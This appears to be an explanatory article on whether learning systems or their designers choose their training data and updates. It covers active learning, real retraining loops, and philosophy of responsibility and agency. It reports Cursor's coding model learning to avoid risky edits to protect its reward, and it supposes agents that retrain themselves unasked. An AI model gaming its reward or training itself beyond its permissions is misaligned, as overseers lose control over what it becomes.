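# Attributing the choice of training data and updates to an AI system or to its designers

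## How a learning system gets its data, goals and updates

A machine-learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote for each situation. In the simplest arrangement, an engineer picks the examples by hand. In many working systems, though, engineers write a rule, and the system runs it over a large pool of data to find the examples it will learn from next. This raises the question of whether the engineers or the system picked those examples.

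Several proposals to restrict AI depend on whether an AI system or its designers choose its training data and updates. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, drew up a list of "red lines" in Beijing. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A company's support chatbot might improve every week by training on transcripts that a rule selects. If the chatbot chose the transcripts, it arguably improved itself, but if the people who wrote the rule chose them, those people assisted at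 every step. The words "on their own" raise the same difficulty in a bill that the US congressman Ro Khanna planned in September 2026, at least as Stan (2026) summarised it in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

Machine learning teachers have long described learners as able to choose their own training examples. A University of Washington course slide, *Choosing the Training Experience*, lists three possible sources of examples: chance, the teacher's choice and the learner's choice. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes that use a board game as the example, described degrees of control. The teacher may pick instructive positions, the learner may ask the teacher about positions it finds confusing, or the learner may play against itself and control everything. In this vocabulary, a learner "chooses" whenever the program's own state determines which example comes next. This is useful for sorting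 algorithms, but a person wrote the program that asks about confusing positions, and the vocabulary doesn't settle whether such a program has chosen anything in the sense that a legislator needs.

### The vocabulary of training

The model is the part of the system that learns. In a chatbot, it is a large neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers inside that function, often billions of them, that determine how it behaves. A training example is one item of data to learn from, such as a customer's question and a good reply. The objective is the score that training is meant to raise or lower. For a chatbot, it might measure how improbable the model rated the good reply, in which case a lower score is better.

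Training changes the weights in small steps called gradient updates. One step looks like this:

w′ = w − η · (average of ∇ℓ(w; x) over all examples x in S)

Here w is the list of current weights, S is the set of training examples, and ℓ(w; x) is the objective on one example x. The gradient ∇ℓ gives, for each weight, how fast ℓ would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers ℓ, and training repeats this step many times. Whoever or whatever chooses S therefore influences how the weights change. The calculation is the same whether a person, a rule or the model itself chose S, so finding out who chose it requires evidence from outside the calculation.

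Retraining means running a further round of these steps on a model that already exists. A system can also change without any change to its weights, through stored notes or records that it looks up when it answers. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fraud-investigation system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that changes in both ways. When a new kind of fraud appears, staff add an entry to a knowledge base, and the system's analysis changes almost at once. Periodic retraining later works the accumulated corrections into the weights. The two kinds of change can look alike from the outside, which is a reason to use "update" broadly, for any lasting change to a system's weights, code, stored memory or settings that alters its later behaviour. A ban that covered only weights would still allow a system to rewrite its own notes.

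### Five decisions in a learning loop

Riddle (1998) gives the standard definition of learning, under which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. The definition does not specify who supplies the experience and the measure. In a system that keeps learning after release, those are two of five decisions that recur in every cycle.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its coding model, Composer, unusually often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor produces a new version about every five hours by reinforcement learning, a kind of training whose objective is a reward for good outcomes. Someone first has to settle which data are available. Cursor's software records how users respond to Composer's work, and each cycle starts from billions of tokens (word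 fragments) of these interactions.

The next decision is which of the available data to use. Cursor's engineers at first discarded every example in which Composer had issued an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. As a result, Composer was not penalised for failing a task if its attempt included an invalid call, and training strengthened a habit of issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting such examples as failures. People had written the original filter, but the model's behaviour determined what it removed, which makes it awkward to credit the selection wholly to either.

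Cursor separately decided what counts as success, and it had to revisit that decision too. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code. Through training, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because code it never wrote could not lower its reward. The rate of editing fell until staff noticed and rewrote the reward.

Somebody must also decide how the system changes. Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights, whereas JD.com's staff can change their system only through its knowledge base. The last decision is whether to put the changed version into use. Cursor runs each candidate through a set of tests and releases it if it shows no significant loss of quality. Jackson and colleagues write "We deploy the checkpoint", which could describe either an engineer approving each version or a script doing so automatically.

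People can supply the training data while a model helps decide which of it is used. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb for which 40 support workers marked up more than 5,000 live cases, noting which of two suggested replies was better, whether they used it and what information was missing. Fixed thresholds and a second language model, acting as a judge, screened these notes. The model-based screening removed 14.3% of the examples before the search components were trained and 34.5% before the component that writes replies was trained. An automated pipeline then retrained, tested and redeployed the system.

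People are involved in JD.com's loop at different points. Retraining starts automatically whenever the share of the system's analyses that experts accept, averaged over seven days, drifts down and drops 5% below its earlier stable level. People set that threshold, and the new training data come from experts' corrections. Over 90 days the system twice recovered from a decline by retraining in this way. Lu and colleagues call the updates "autonomous", but here the word means little more than that nobody has to start them.

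### Five versions of one assistant

The five test cases below are hypothetical versions of the same customer-support assistant at an online shop. Real systems make poor test cases because they mix so many arrangements.

1. An engineer reads through the week's transcripts, picks 500 and retrains the assistant on them.
2. A fixed rule picks the 500 transcripts that the model is least sure of, meaning those where its probabilities are spread most evenly over different replies. Retraining then runs automatically. Engineers wrote the rule months ago, and nobody looks at the weekly selection.
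3. Engineers prompt the model to write practice examples. A fixed test, which the engineers also wrote, decides which ones go into training.
4. The assistant is now an agent, a model that can use software tools and carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. A manager tells it to "raise the resolution rate", the share of customers' problems that end up solved. Nobody mentions training. The agent decides to retrain itself and picks the data.
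5. The same agent has instructions only to answer customers. It starts training itself.

Airbnb's loop falls somewhere between cases 1 and 2, and JD.com's is close to case 2. Those two cases differ mostly in timing. In both, an engineer decides what makes a transcript worth learning from, but does so every week in case 1 and only once in case 2. In case 3 people no longer supply the content. In case 4 they supply a goal and leave the means open, and in case 5 they have not even asked for an improvement. Cases 4 and 5 can happen only if somebody has given the agent access to the company's training tools, so people contribute something even in case 5.

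### Cause, goal and responsibility

"Who chose the 500 transcripts?" can mean at least three things: what caused this set to be selected rather than another, whose goal the choice served, or who is accountable if the retrained assistant starts giving customers bad advice. These questions often have different answers.

Lawyers commonly test whether something caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. In case 2, the rule and the model's weights are both causes, because changing either would have produced different transcripts. In case 5, the causes include the agent's behaviour, the training that produced it and the person who handed over the access. This test counts too many causes to settle an attribution by itself, since a system's designers are among the causes of everything it does. One has to select among the causes, and people do so by criteria that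 have little to do with whether the outcome depended on them.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate the user and the AI as causes on a scale from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose hacking as the means, the user scored 51 and the AI 80. The scores were similar (48 and 78) when the AI also chose the goal. Participants blamed the user more in the first version and the AI more in the other two. In the first version, they rated the user as more of a cause even though they thought the outcome depended about equally on both parties.

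So these participants looked mainly at who chose the means. If that carries over from bank theft to retraining, which is a guess, most people would attribute the choice in case 4 to the agent, even though the manager set the goal. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause too, and the user's rating fell while the AI's stayed the same.

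The cases group differently when sorted by whose goal the selection serves. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon discusses a scheme by the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman that separates a machine's causal influence from its "acting for" someone, as a trading program acts for an investor who never sees the individual trades. In cases 1 to 3, the selection serves the company's goal. It also does in case 4 if the agent retrains itself to solve more problems. In case 5, the agent may have started training because better answers serve the customers it was told to serve, in which case the goal is still the company's, or the training may serve something nobody asked for. An observer would need evidence about the agent's reasons to tell which.

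Johnson and Noorman's third category is autonomy. In engineering, the word means operating without human control, while in moral philosophy it means choosing freely enough to deserve praise or blame. Tollon would stop applying the word to machines, partly because the engineering sense inaccurately describes how people develop such systems.

*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) lists three conditions for moral responsibility that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and weigh the consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. A party can meet the first condition and still deny responsibility. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) describes Tesla's response to a fatal 2016 crash of one of its cars in "autopilot" mode. The company promised better sensors, which came close to admitting a causal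 part, but it also insisted that the customer is always in control and responsible.

A tribunal can also decide who is responsible for an error without knowing what caused it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its support chatbot. The tribunal called it a "remarkable submission" that the chatbot might be responsible for its own actions, and treated the chatbot as just a part of the airline's website (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that apparently nobody presented evidence on how the chatbot worked or who had programmed it.

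California law makes a similar separation. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

Some philosophers fear that nobody will be responsible for what learning systems do, because no one can predict or control it. Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone, since a person who knowingly runs dangerous equipment on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the damage. That seems right for case 2, where the engineers chose the rule even though they cannot say which transcripts it will pick. Nyholm also holds that present machines do not act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage them in a kind of collaboration.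 Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that people supervise the machines but denies that this amounts to collaboration. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, raises a practical problem that remains whoever is right, which is that many people may have contributed to a system without working together. In case 2, one engineer may have written the rule, another set the schedule and a third left the company before the first run.

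Applying a ban on self-improvement requires knowing whether the system improved itself, even when it is clear who is responsible for what it does. If the agent in case 5 retrains itself and then misleads a customer in California, who sues, the company cannot defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. A regulator enforcing the Beijing red line could still correctly find that the agent had improved itself without explicit human approval.

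## Selection by a rule that people wrote

In case 2, a rule that engineers wrote months ago picks 500 transcripts each week for the assistant to train on. Researchers call this active learning. Raw data such as customer messages are often plentiful, but labels, the correct answers, are expensive because a person usually has to supply them. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2010) attributes the choice to the learning algorithm, explaining that it may need fewer labels if it is "allowed to choose the data from which it learns".

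### Uncertainty sampling

Active learning usually runs in a loop, which IEEE's *Active learning* describes. The model ranks every item in a large pool of unlabelled data. A person labels the top items, the model trains on them, and the retrained model ranks the pool again. Case 2 has no person in the loop, so the labels have to come from the transcripts themselves, which might record whether a customer eventually got a refund.

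The default way to rank the pool is uncertainty sampling, which picks the items whose correct answer the model is least sure of. A common measure of how unsure it is, called entropy, is

H(x) = − Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x), summed over every possible answer y

Here x is a message and P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. If there are only two possible answers, and the model gives one of them probability p, this becomes

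H = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The result is 0 bits when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. With two possible answers, the rule therefore picks the item whose probability is closest to 0.5, as Ko points out in *Active Learning* (2016).

Suppose the model predicts whether a message asks for a refund. It gives message A a probability of 0.52, message B 0.70 and message C 0.95. The formula gives 0.52 × 0.943 + 0.48 × 1.059, or about 0.999 bits, for A. It gives about 0.881 bits for B and about 0.286 for C, so the rule selects A.

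The next pick depends on A's label. Suppose a very simple model has one weight for each word. It adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a total s, and converts the total into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The totals for A, B and C are then about 0.08, 0.85 and 2.94. A gradient update on A subtracts η(p − y) from the weight of every word in A, where y is 1 if A was a refund request and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose also that η is 1 and that A shares five words with C and none with B.

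If A was not a refund request, each of its words loses 0.52. C's total falls by five times that, to 0.34, and its probability drops from 0.95 to 0.585. B doesn't change, so the prediction for C is now less certain than the one for B. If A was a refund request, each of its words gains 0.48, C's total rises to 5.34, and the prediction for C becomes almost certain.

| | Before the update | After, if A was not a refund request | After, if A was a refund request |
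|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.52 (0.999 bits) | already used | already used |
| Message B | 0.70 (0.881 bits) | 0.70 (0.881 bits) | 0.70 (0.881 bits) |
| Message C | 0.95 (0.286 bits) | 0.585 (0.979 bits) | 0.995 (0.04 bits) |
| The rule picks | A | C | B |

An engineer can also change which items are picked without changing the weights, by using a different formula. Two popular alternatives to entropy are least confidence, which picks the item whose most probable answer has the lowest probability, and margin, which picks the item with the smallest gap between the probabilities of its two most probable answers. All three formulas give the same ranking when there are two possible answers, but their rankings can differ when there are three. Suppose the model gives message D probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and message E probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Margin picks D, which has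 a gap of 0.01, compared with 0.15 for E. Least confidence and entropy both pick E, which has an entropy of 1.54 bits, compared with 1.07 for D. *Active Learning* (2014), a set of lecture slides, lists five families of rule besides uncertainty sampling, including query by committee, which keeps several models and picks the items on which their predictions differ most.

The picks change if somebody edits the formula, and also if training alters the weights. Most of the disagreement about who chose the data comes from treating one of these facts as more important than the other.

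### Curricula, self-play and filters

A curriculum is a rule that sets which tasks a learner practises and in what order. One kind gives priority to the tasks on which the learner has recently improved the most. Suppose that over the last thousand examples the assistant's score has risen from 40% to 55% on delivery questions and from 90% to 91% on returns, but has stayed at 10% on garbled messages. The rule then selects delivery questions until that score levels off. Uncertainty sampling could select many garbled messages to little benefit, because the model's uncertainty about them may stay high however long it trains. When an engineer prefers the progress rule for this reason, it is the engineer and not the program who has judged what is worth learning.

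The degrees of control that Riddle described follow a scale in Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). Self-play, in which a game program learns by playing against a copy of itself, is at the far end, where the learner has complete control. The program can either try positions it has never seen or practice small variations of lines of play that already look promising. Programmers often settle this choice with a number that fixes how often the program tries an unproven move. "Complete control" on Mitchell's scale means that no teacher supplies the examples, so a person may still have written the whole procedure for generating them.

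Companies that train large language models also filter their data. A typical filter is a small model trained to distinguish text its developers consider good from text they consider bad. It scores every document, and the pipeline discards those below a threshold. Similarly, in Airbnb's support system, a second language model screens the support workers' notes before training. Such a filter is hard to place on Mitchell's scale. It seems to be a teacher, because the learner has no control over its examples, but it is itself a program, and no person wrote its weights.

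### The argument that the designers choose

People wrote the instructions behind all of these procedures. That suggests a short argument for crediting the picks to them:

1. Each pick follows from the rule and its inputs.
2. People wrote the rule.
3. Whoever writes a rule makes the choices that it yields.
4. Therefore, the people who wrote the rule made each pick.

The idea is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, a passage that Turing (1950) made famous by arguing against it. Her notes also include a program in which the engine follows one of two courses depending on an intermediate result. She evidently didn't think that such branching amounted to originating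 anything, and a selection rule does the same kind of branching on a larger scale.

The argument came up again in 1960 in the journal *Science*, in an exchange between the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, who had built a checkers program that learned from experience. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was IBM's learning checkers machines, which were Samuel's work. In his reply, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel restated the belief almost word for word and made an exception only for the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by the programmer's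 rules. In case 2, the engineers intend to improve the assistant, and the apparent intention to train on a particular transcript, such as number 317, is a subsidiary one.

In the worked example, the label on message A determined whether the rule picked B or C next. That label came from a customer, so something the programmer hadn't put in affected the result. Someone can therefore disagree with Samuel without believing either in magic or that human will is an illusion, which he thought were the only options.

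Wiener's earlier view was closer to Samuel's. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quotes Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and adds that Wiener's later fears had proved "largely unjustified". This judgment concerns how dangerous computers had turned out to be by 1981 and does not settle who makes a learning program's choices.

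### Weights that nobody wrote

Each pick follows from the rule and its inputs. Even if the program breaks ties at random, an engineer who records the random numbers can reproduce every pick. This is little reason to attribute the picks to the people who wrote the rule, because each pick also depends heavily on the inputs. These include the model's weights, which came out of training, and no engineer decided that the words in message A should lose 0.52 each.

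A defender of the argument can reply that engineers produced the weights indirectly, by choosing the training procedure and the data. This is more convincing for a model trained once on a collection its developers assembled than for one that keeps learning from its users. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the programmer of a learning machine hands part of the control over it to the environment in which it operates. In case 2, that environment is the shop's customers. If hundreds of them start asking about a recalled kettle, the model will be unsure how to answer and the rule will pick their messages. The customers then have a large part in the selection, but debates about "the system or its designers" tend to leave them out.

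People also wrote the rule in case 2, if "the rule" means the entropy formula and the schedule. Turing asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules ought to describe completely how it will react to anything that might happen to it. He answered that the rules that change are lesser ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. If we extend his comparison, the entropy formula is like the constitution, and the weights are like the laws that a legislature, rather than the constitution's framers, writes under it.

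Wiener described the same two levels in game-playing programs. The simplest kind rates each possible move by adding up factors such as the pieces gained and their mobility, each with a fixed weight. A learning program periodically works out which weights would have best fitted its won and lost games, then plays with those. People still supply the list of factors, but Wiener held that such programs show originality, both in their tactics and in how they weight their strategy. People don't supply even the list of factors for a modern neural network, so they wrote less of what governs its picks.

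### Picks that nobody foresaw

People who choose something normally have some idea of what they are choosing. The engineers in case 2 don't know which transcripts the rule will select, which counts against the claim that whoever writes a rule makes the choices that result from it.

Turing reported that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He admitted that a critic could credit the surprise to a creative act by Turing, not to the machine. But he thought that people who deny that machines can surprise anyone make a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, which is to assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. A person can understand the entropy formula perfectly and have no idea which of 40,000 transcripts it will rank highest. People understand even less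 about what a learning machine will do. Turing expected that such a machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, even if the teacher could predict its behaviour to some extent.

Wiener was more concerned with speed. He wrote that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task, when criticism no longer does any good. Speed is less of a problem in case 2, because the program draws up its list before training starts, and an engineer could spend a day or two reading the 500 transcripts and strike some out. The engineers don't know what it picked because they decided not to look. At Cursor, however, new versions of the coding model follow one another too quickly for anyone to read the data first.

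Still, a selection does not belong to the machine just because people failed to foresee it. Turing's essay describes a small program he wrote for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next. Few people would conclude that the program chose its answers in any interesting sense. A lottery drum is also unpredictable. If the engineers' ignorance shows that they did not choose transcript 317, perhaps nobody chose it.

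### Whose moves a chess program makes

If whoever writes a rule makes its choices, then programmers make every move their chess program plays, since the moves follow from its inputs and the rules they wrote. This is odd, because the moves may be far better than any the programmers could find. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, learning checkers programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them. If those people had made the programs' moves, they would have played beyond their own ability. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* recounts a historic game in which Samuel's program beat a human player, Robert Nealey. Samuel deserves a great deal of credit for that win, but it would be strange to say that he beat Nealey at checkers.

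A defender can accept this and still keep much of the original conclusion, because choosing a policy is different from choosing each thing that falls under it. Suppose a tax official orders an audit of the 500 returns with the largest deductions, and one belongs to a dentist the official has never heard of. The official did not choose to audit that dentist in particular, but is still responsible for the policy, and the dentist can complain to the official if it seems unfair. In the same way, the engineers in case 2 chose that the assistant would train on whatever it was least sure of, so the selection is attributable to them even though they did not choose transcript 317. Samuel's talk of subsidiary intentions fits this weaker claim quite well.

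This reply seems right, but how much authorship people have depends on how much their policy determines. The engineers in case 2 can say in advance what all 500 transcripts will have in common and why they wanted transcripts like that. The manager in case 4, who told an agent to raise the resolution rate, could not have said in advance that there would be any training. Writing an instruction is enough for some kind of authorship in both cases, but the manager's share in the choice of data is much smaller.

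People can also write a policy without foreseeing its effects. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it fills with bottles that nobody will buy. Cursor's engineers made a similar, smaller mistake when they filtered out examples with invalid tool calls, which strengthened a bad habit in their model. Neither the owner nor the engineers chose these results, but they did choose the policies that produced them. Once the engineers understood the problem, they rewrote the filter. They could correct the effect because they controlled the policy, which is perhaps the most practical reason for calling the selection theirs.

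### Structuring and triggering causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between two kinds of cause makes the split between policy and instance more precise. An event usually has a triggering cause, which sets it off, and a structuring cause, which arranged things so that the trigger would have that effect. When someone presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ringing. The electrician who wired the button to the bell is part of the structuring cause, even if they did the wiring years earlier.

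In case 2, transcript 317 enters the pool, and the model's probabilities for it spread almost evenly over the possible replies. When the weekly job runs, that even spread triggers the pick. One structuring cause is the engineers' rule, which links high entropy to selection. The other is earlier training, on data that came largely from customers, which linked the wording of transcript 317 to an even spread of probabilities. So the answer to "who chose this?" depends on which contrast the speaker has in mind. The assistant trains on confusing transcripts rather than typical ones because the engineers set it up that way. But explaining why it trained on number 317 rather than 318 requires mentioning what the model had learned, and the engineers may have nothing useful to say about that.

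Dretske also held that behaviour is a system's own action when an internal state causes it through a connection that learning established, partly because the state correlates with some condition. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) explains this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system has a state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and because eating them brings a reward, learning connects that state to pecking. On Dretske's account, the pecking is then the bird's own action. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and switches on the heating, but this is not the thermostat's own action because its makers built in the connection.

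By this standard, the selection step in case 2 resembles the thermostat. The model learned how to spread its probabilities, but it did not learn to select transcripts where the spread is even, because engineers wrote that rule. Dretske's account would therefore not treat the selection as something the assistant does in its own right. That would change with a small redesign in which the engineers replaced the entropy formula with a second network and rewarded it whenever its picks improved the assistant's test scores. After enough training, that network would select certain transcripts because it had learned to, and its picks would seem to meet Dretske's conditions, even though people had set the reward.

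It isn't obvious that learning should matter so much. Butlin reports an objection by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that Dretske never made clear why learning has to set up the connection, when evolution or design might do so instead. Butlin partly defends the learning requirement, because without it plants and simple devices such as thermostats would count as agents. Butlin also thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because an ordinary image classifier satisfies them without pursuing any goal. Formal tests of agency therefore require more than a learned connection. This dispute makes little difference to the plain entropy rule, which fails Dretske's test. Dropping the learning requirement would make the rule count as an agent only by making thermostats count as agents too.

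### The responsibility gap

If the engineers did not choose transcript 317, they might hope to escape blame for what the assistant learned from it. Matthias argued in 2004 that designers of learning machines can sometimes escape blame in roughly this way. The argument relies on two of the usual conditions for responsibility, knowledge and the freedom to act otherwise, which work well enough for ordinary machines. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Users learn what a product will do from its instructions, whether written or implied, and so take over control of it from the maker.

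Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour keeps changing after the sale. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns from traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he or she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the wait. A mathematical proof that waiting times will settle at the best possible average would not help the executive, because a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors along the way. The lift's operator had no more control over the wait than the manufacturer did. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. In this view, such errors "must be attributed to the machine itself", but a lift cannot bear responsibility, and no person had enough control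 to bear it instead.

Critics have concentrated on the argument's step from "nobody controlled this outcome" to "nobody is responsible for it". Nyholm's example of the randomising algorithm, in which unpredictability is no excuse, applies here. Matthias came close to conceding something similar in a footnote, allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts at all if the manual did not warn of the dangers, but set this aside as "a different point". It looks like the main point for the engineers in case 2, who could not control which transcripts the rule would pick but did control whether to retrain the assistant automatically, whether anyone would check the result, and what the assistant could promise to a customer.

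Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, separate the two questions more sharply. They reject Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's claim that the behaviour of computational artefacts is in the control of the people who design them. They argue that machine-learning systems are not fully under human control and that some have a degree of agency, but insist that recognising this agency does not shift any moral responsibility onto the system. They compare developers to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring even though the employee made the choice that caused harm. The same reasoning applies if nobody made the choice, as may be true of transcript 317.

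Philosophers have not settled whether a responsibility gap exists. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names Matthias and Robert Sparrow as the main philosophers who think that nobody can justly be held responsible when, for example, a self-driving car hits someone. Matthias later proposed criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility in *From coder to creator* (2009), which would avoid the question of whether machines have minds. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling large companies such as Google and Apple. That makes sense only if there are people behind the machines whom the law can reach.

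Matthias's best defence is that society cannot do without these machines. If no predictable machine could explore Mars, or diagnose cancer where there is no pathologist, it seems unfair to blame someone for building an unpredictable one. This may hold for a Mars rover, but it is much less persuasive for a shop's support assistant, since the shop could return to case 1 and pay an engineer to pick the transcripts by hand.

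## Tests for whether a choice belongs to the system

Dretske's account depends on a system's history, specifically on whether learning or a designer connected an internal state to a behaviour. Other tests depend on what the system does now, or on what it would do if circumstances changed. Most come from researchers who wanted to recognise agents, broadly defined as any system that acts in pursuit of a goal, but the tests also apply to the selection of training data.

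### Whether a choice depends on its effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A system's policy determines what it does given what it observes. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

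Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The causal diagram links three variables:

choice → position → cheese

Each variable also has a mechanism, the setting that governs it: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the probability that the cheese is on the right. An experimenter changes one of the last two, leaves the other alone and lets the mouse learn from repeated trials. At first, going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, these figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. The experimenter therefore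 draws an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule.

Further experiments separate goals from means. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The mouse would also stop responding to the cheese's location if its choice had no effect on where it went. A variable counts as a decision only if its mechanism responds to a goal in this way, and only while the choice affects the outcome.

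Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still turn the heater on whenever the room got cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process (the people and procedure that produced it) is an agent.

Case 2 works the same way. Suppose uncertain transcripts stop being useful, perhaps because most of them now come from a broken web form. The entropy rule would keep selecting them until the engineers noticed and rewrote it, as Cursor's engineers did with their filter. The rule alone therefore fails the test, but the rule and the engineers together pass it.

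The rule's picks change in response to labels, as they did when the label on message A determined whether the rule picked B or C next, but they would have changed in the same way if training on uncertain messages had been making the assistant worse. Having many transcripts to pick from doesn't make the rule adaptive either. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post on the same approach, treats freedom as a matter of degree and points out that a thermostat can choose only the heater's output. The entropy rule has far more freedom than a thermostat because it can return any 500 of 40,000 transcripts.

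The verdict would change if the engineers replaced the formula with the second network that seemed to meet Dretske's conditions. That network's reward depends on the assistant's test scores, so it would learn to avoid uncertain transcripts once they stopped raising those scores, even if the engineers did nothing. It would pass by itself for as long as that training continued.

The table puts all five cases through the test.

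| Case | Change in the world | Would the assistant's choice change? | Would people's choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineer picks | The usual kind of transcript stops helping | It makes no choice | Yes, the engineer picks others |
| 2. Entropy rule | Uncertain transcripts stop helping | No | Yes, once the engineers notice |
| 3. Model writes examples | One style of example stops helping | Only if the engineers show it past results | Yes, they change the prompt or the test |
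| 4. Agent told to raise the resolution rate | Retraining stops raising the rate | Yes, if it checks the rate and tries something else | Perhaps not, since the manager may not know about the training |
| 5. Agent starts training unasked | Retraining stops serving the agent's purpose | Yes, if it had a purpose and sees the results | No, unless somebody discovers the training |

The test gives the same result for cases 4 and 5, because the result depends on whether a choice responds to a goal, not on where the goal came from. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adapts the definition for systems built on language models and says that it covers autonomy in choosing means but not the stronger kind, in which a system generates its own goals.

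### Models with frozen weights

Kenton and colleagues also consider programs trained by reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, since it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They say the trained policy is "in general" not an agent, because its weights no longer change and so it cannot adapt.

This conclusion seems hasty for language models, whose behaviour can change greatly within one conversation. If the agent in case 4 learns that a bug makes the retraining tool use the files it should discard, the agent can swap the files without any change to its weights. Miehling and colleagues grade adaptation accordingly. A thermostat has none, a language model adapts to context, an advanced robotic gripper updates its own parameters, and a human can reflect on a strategy and abandon it.

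Whether the model's policy changed after the news about the bug depends on what "policy" means. If it means a function from the system's entire history to its next action, the policy stayed the same, because a frozen model is a fixed function from the conversation so far to the next piece of text, and the news was just a different input. But in that sense a person might not adapt either, since someone could describe a person as a fixed function from a lifetime of experience to their next action. The mouse example suggests a narrower meaning, in which the policy is how the system acts in one round and earlier rounds can alter it. A long session in which an agent tries something, sees the result and tries again contains many such rounds.

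So frozen weights don't disqualify the agents in cases 4 and 5. An investigator could test them by giving the agent a copy of the training tools with the effects reversed and letting it see the results. If it kept submitting the same data, its selection was probably a habit. The model's flexibility in conversation doesn't matter in case 2, because nobody tells the model anything about the selection and the rule uses only its probabilities.

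### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

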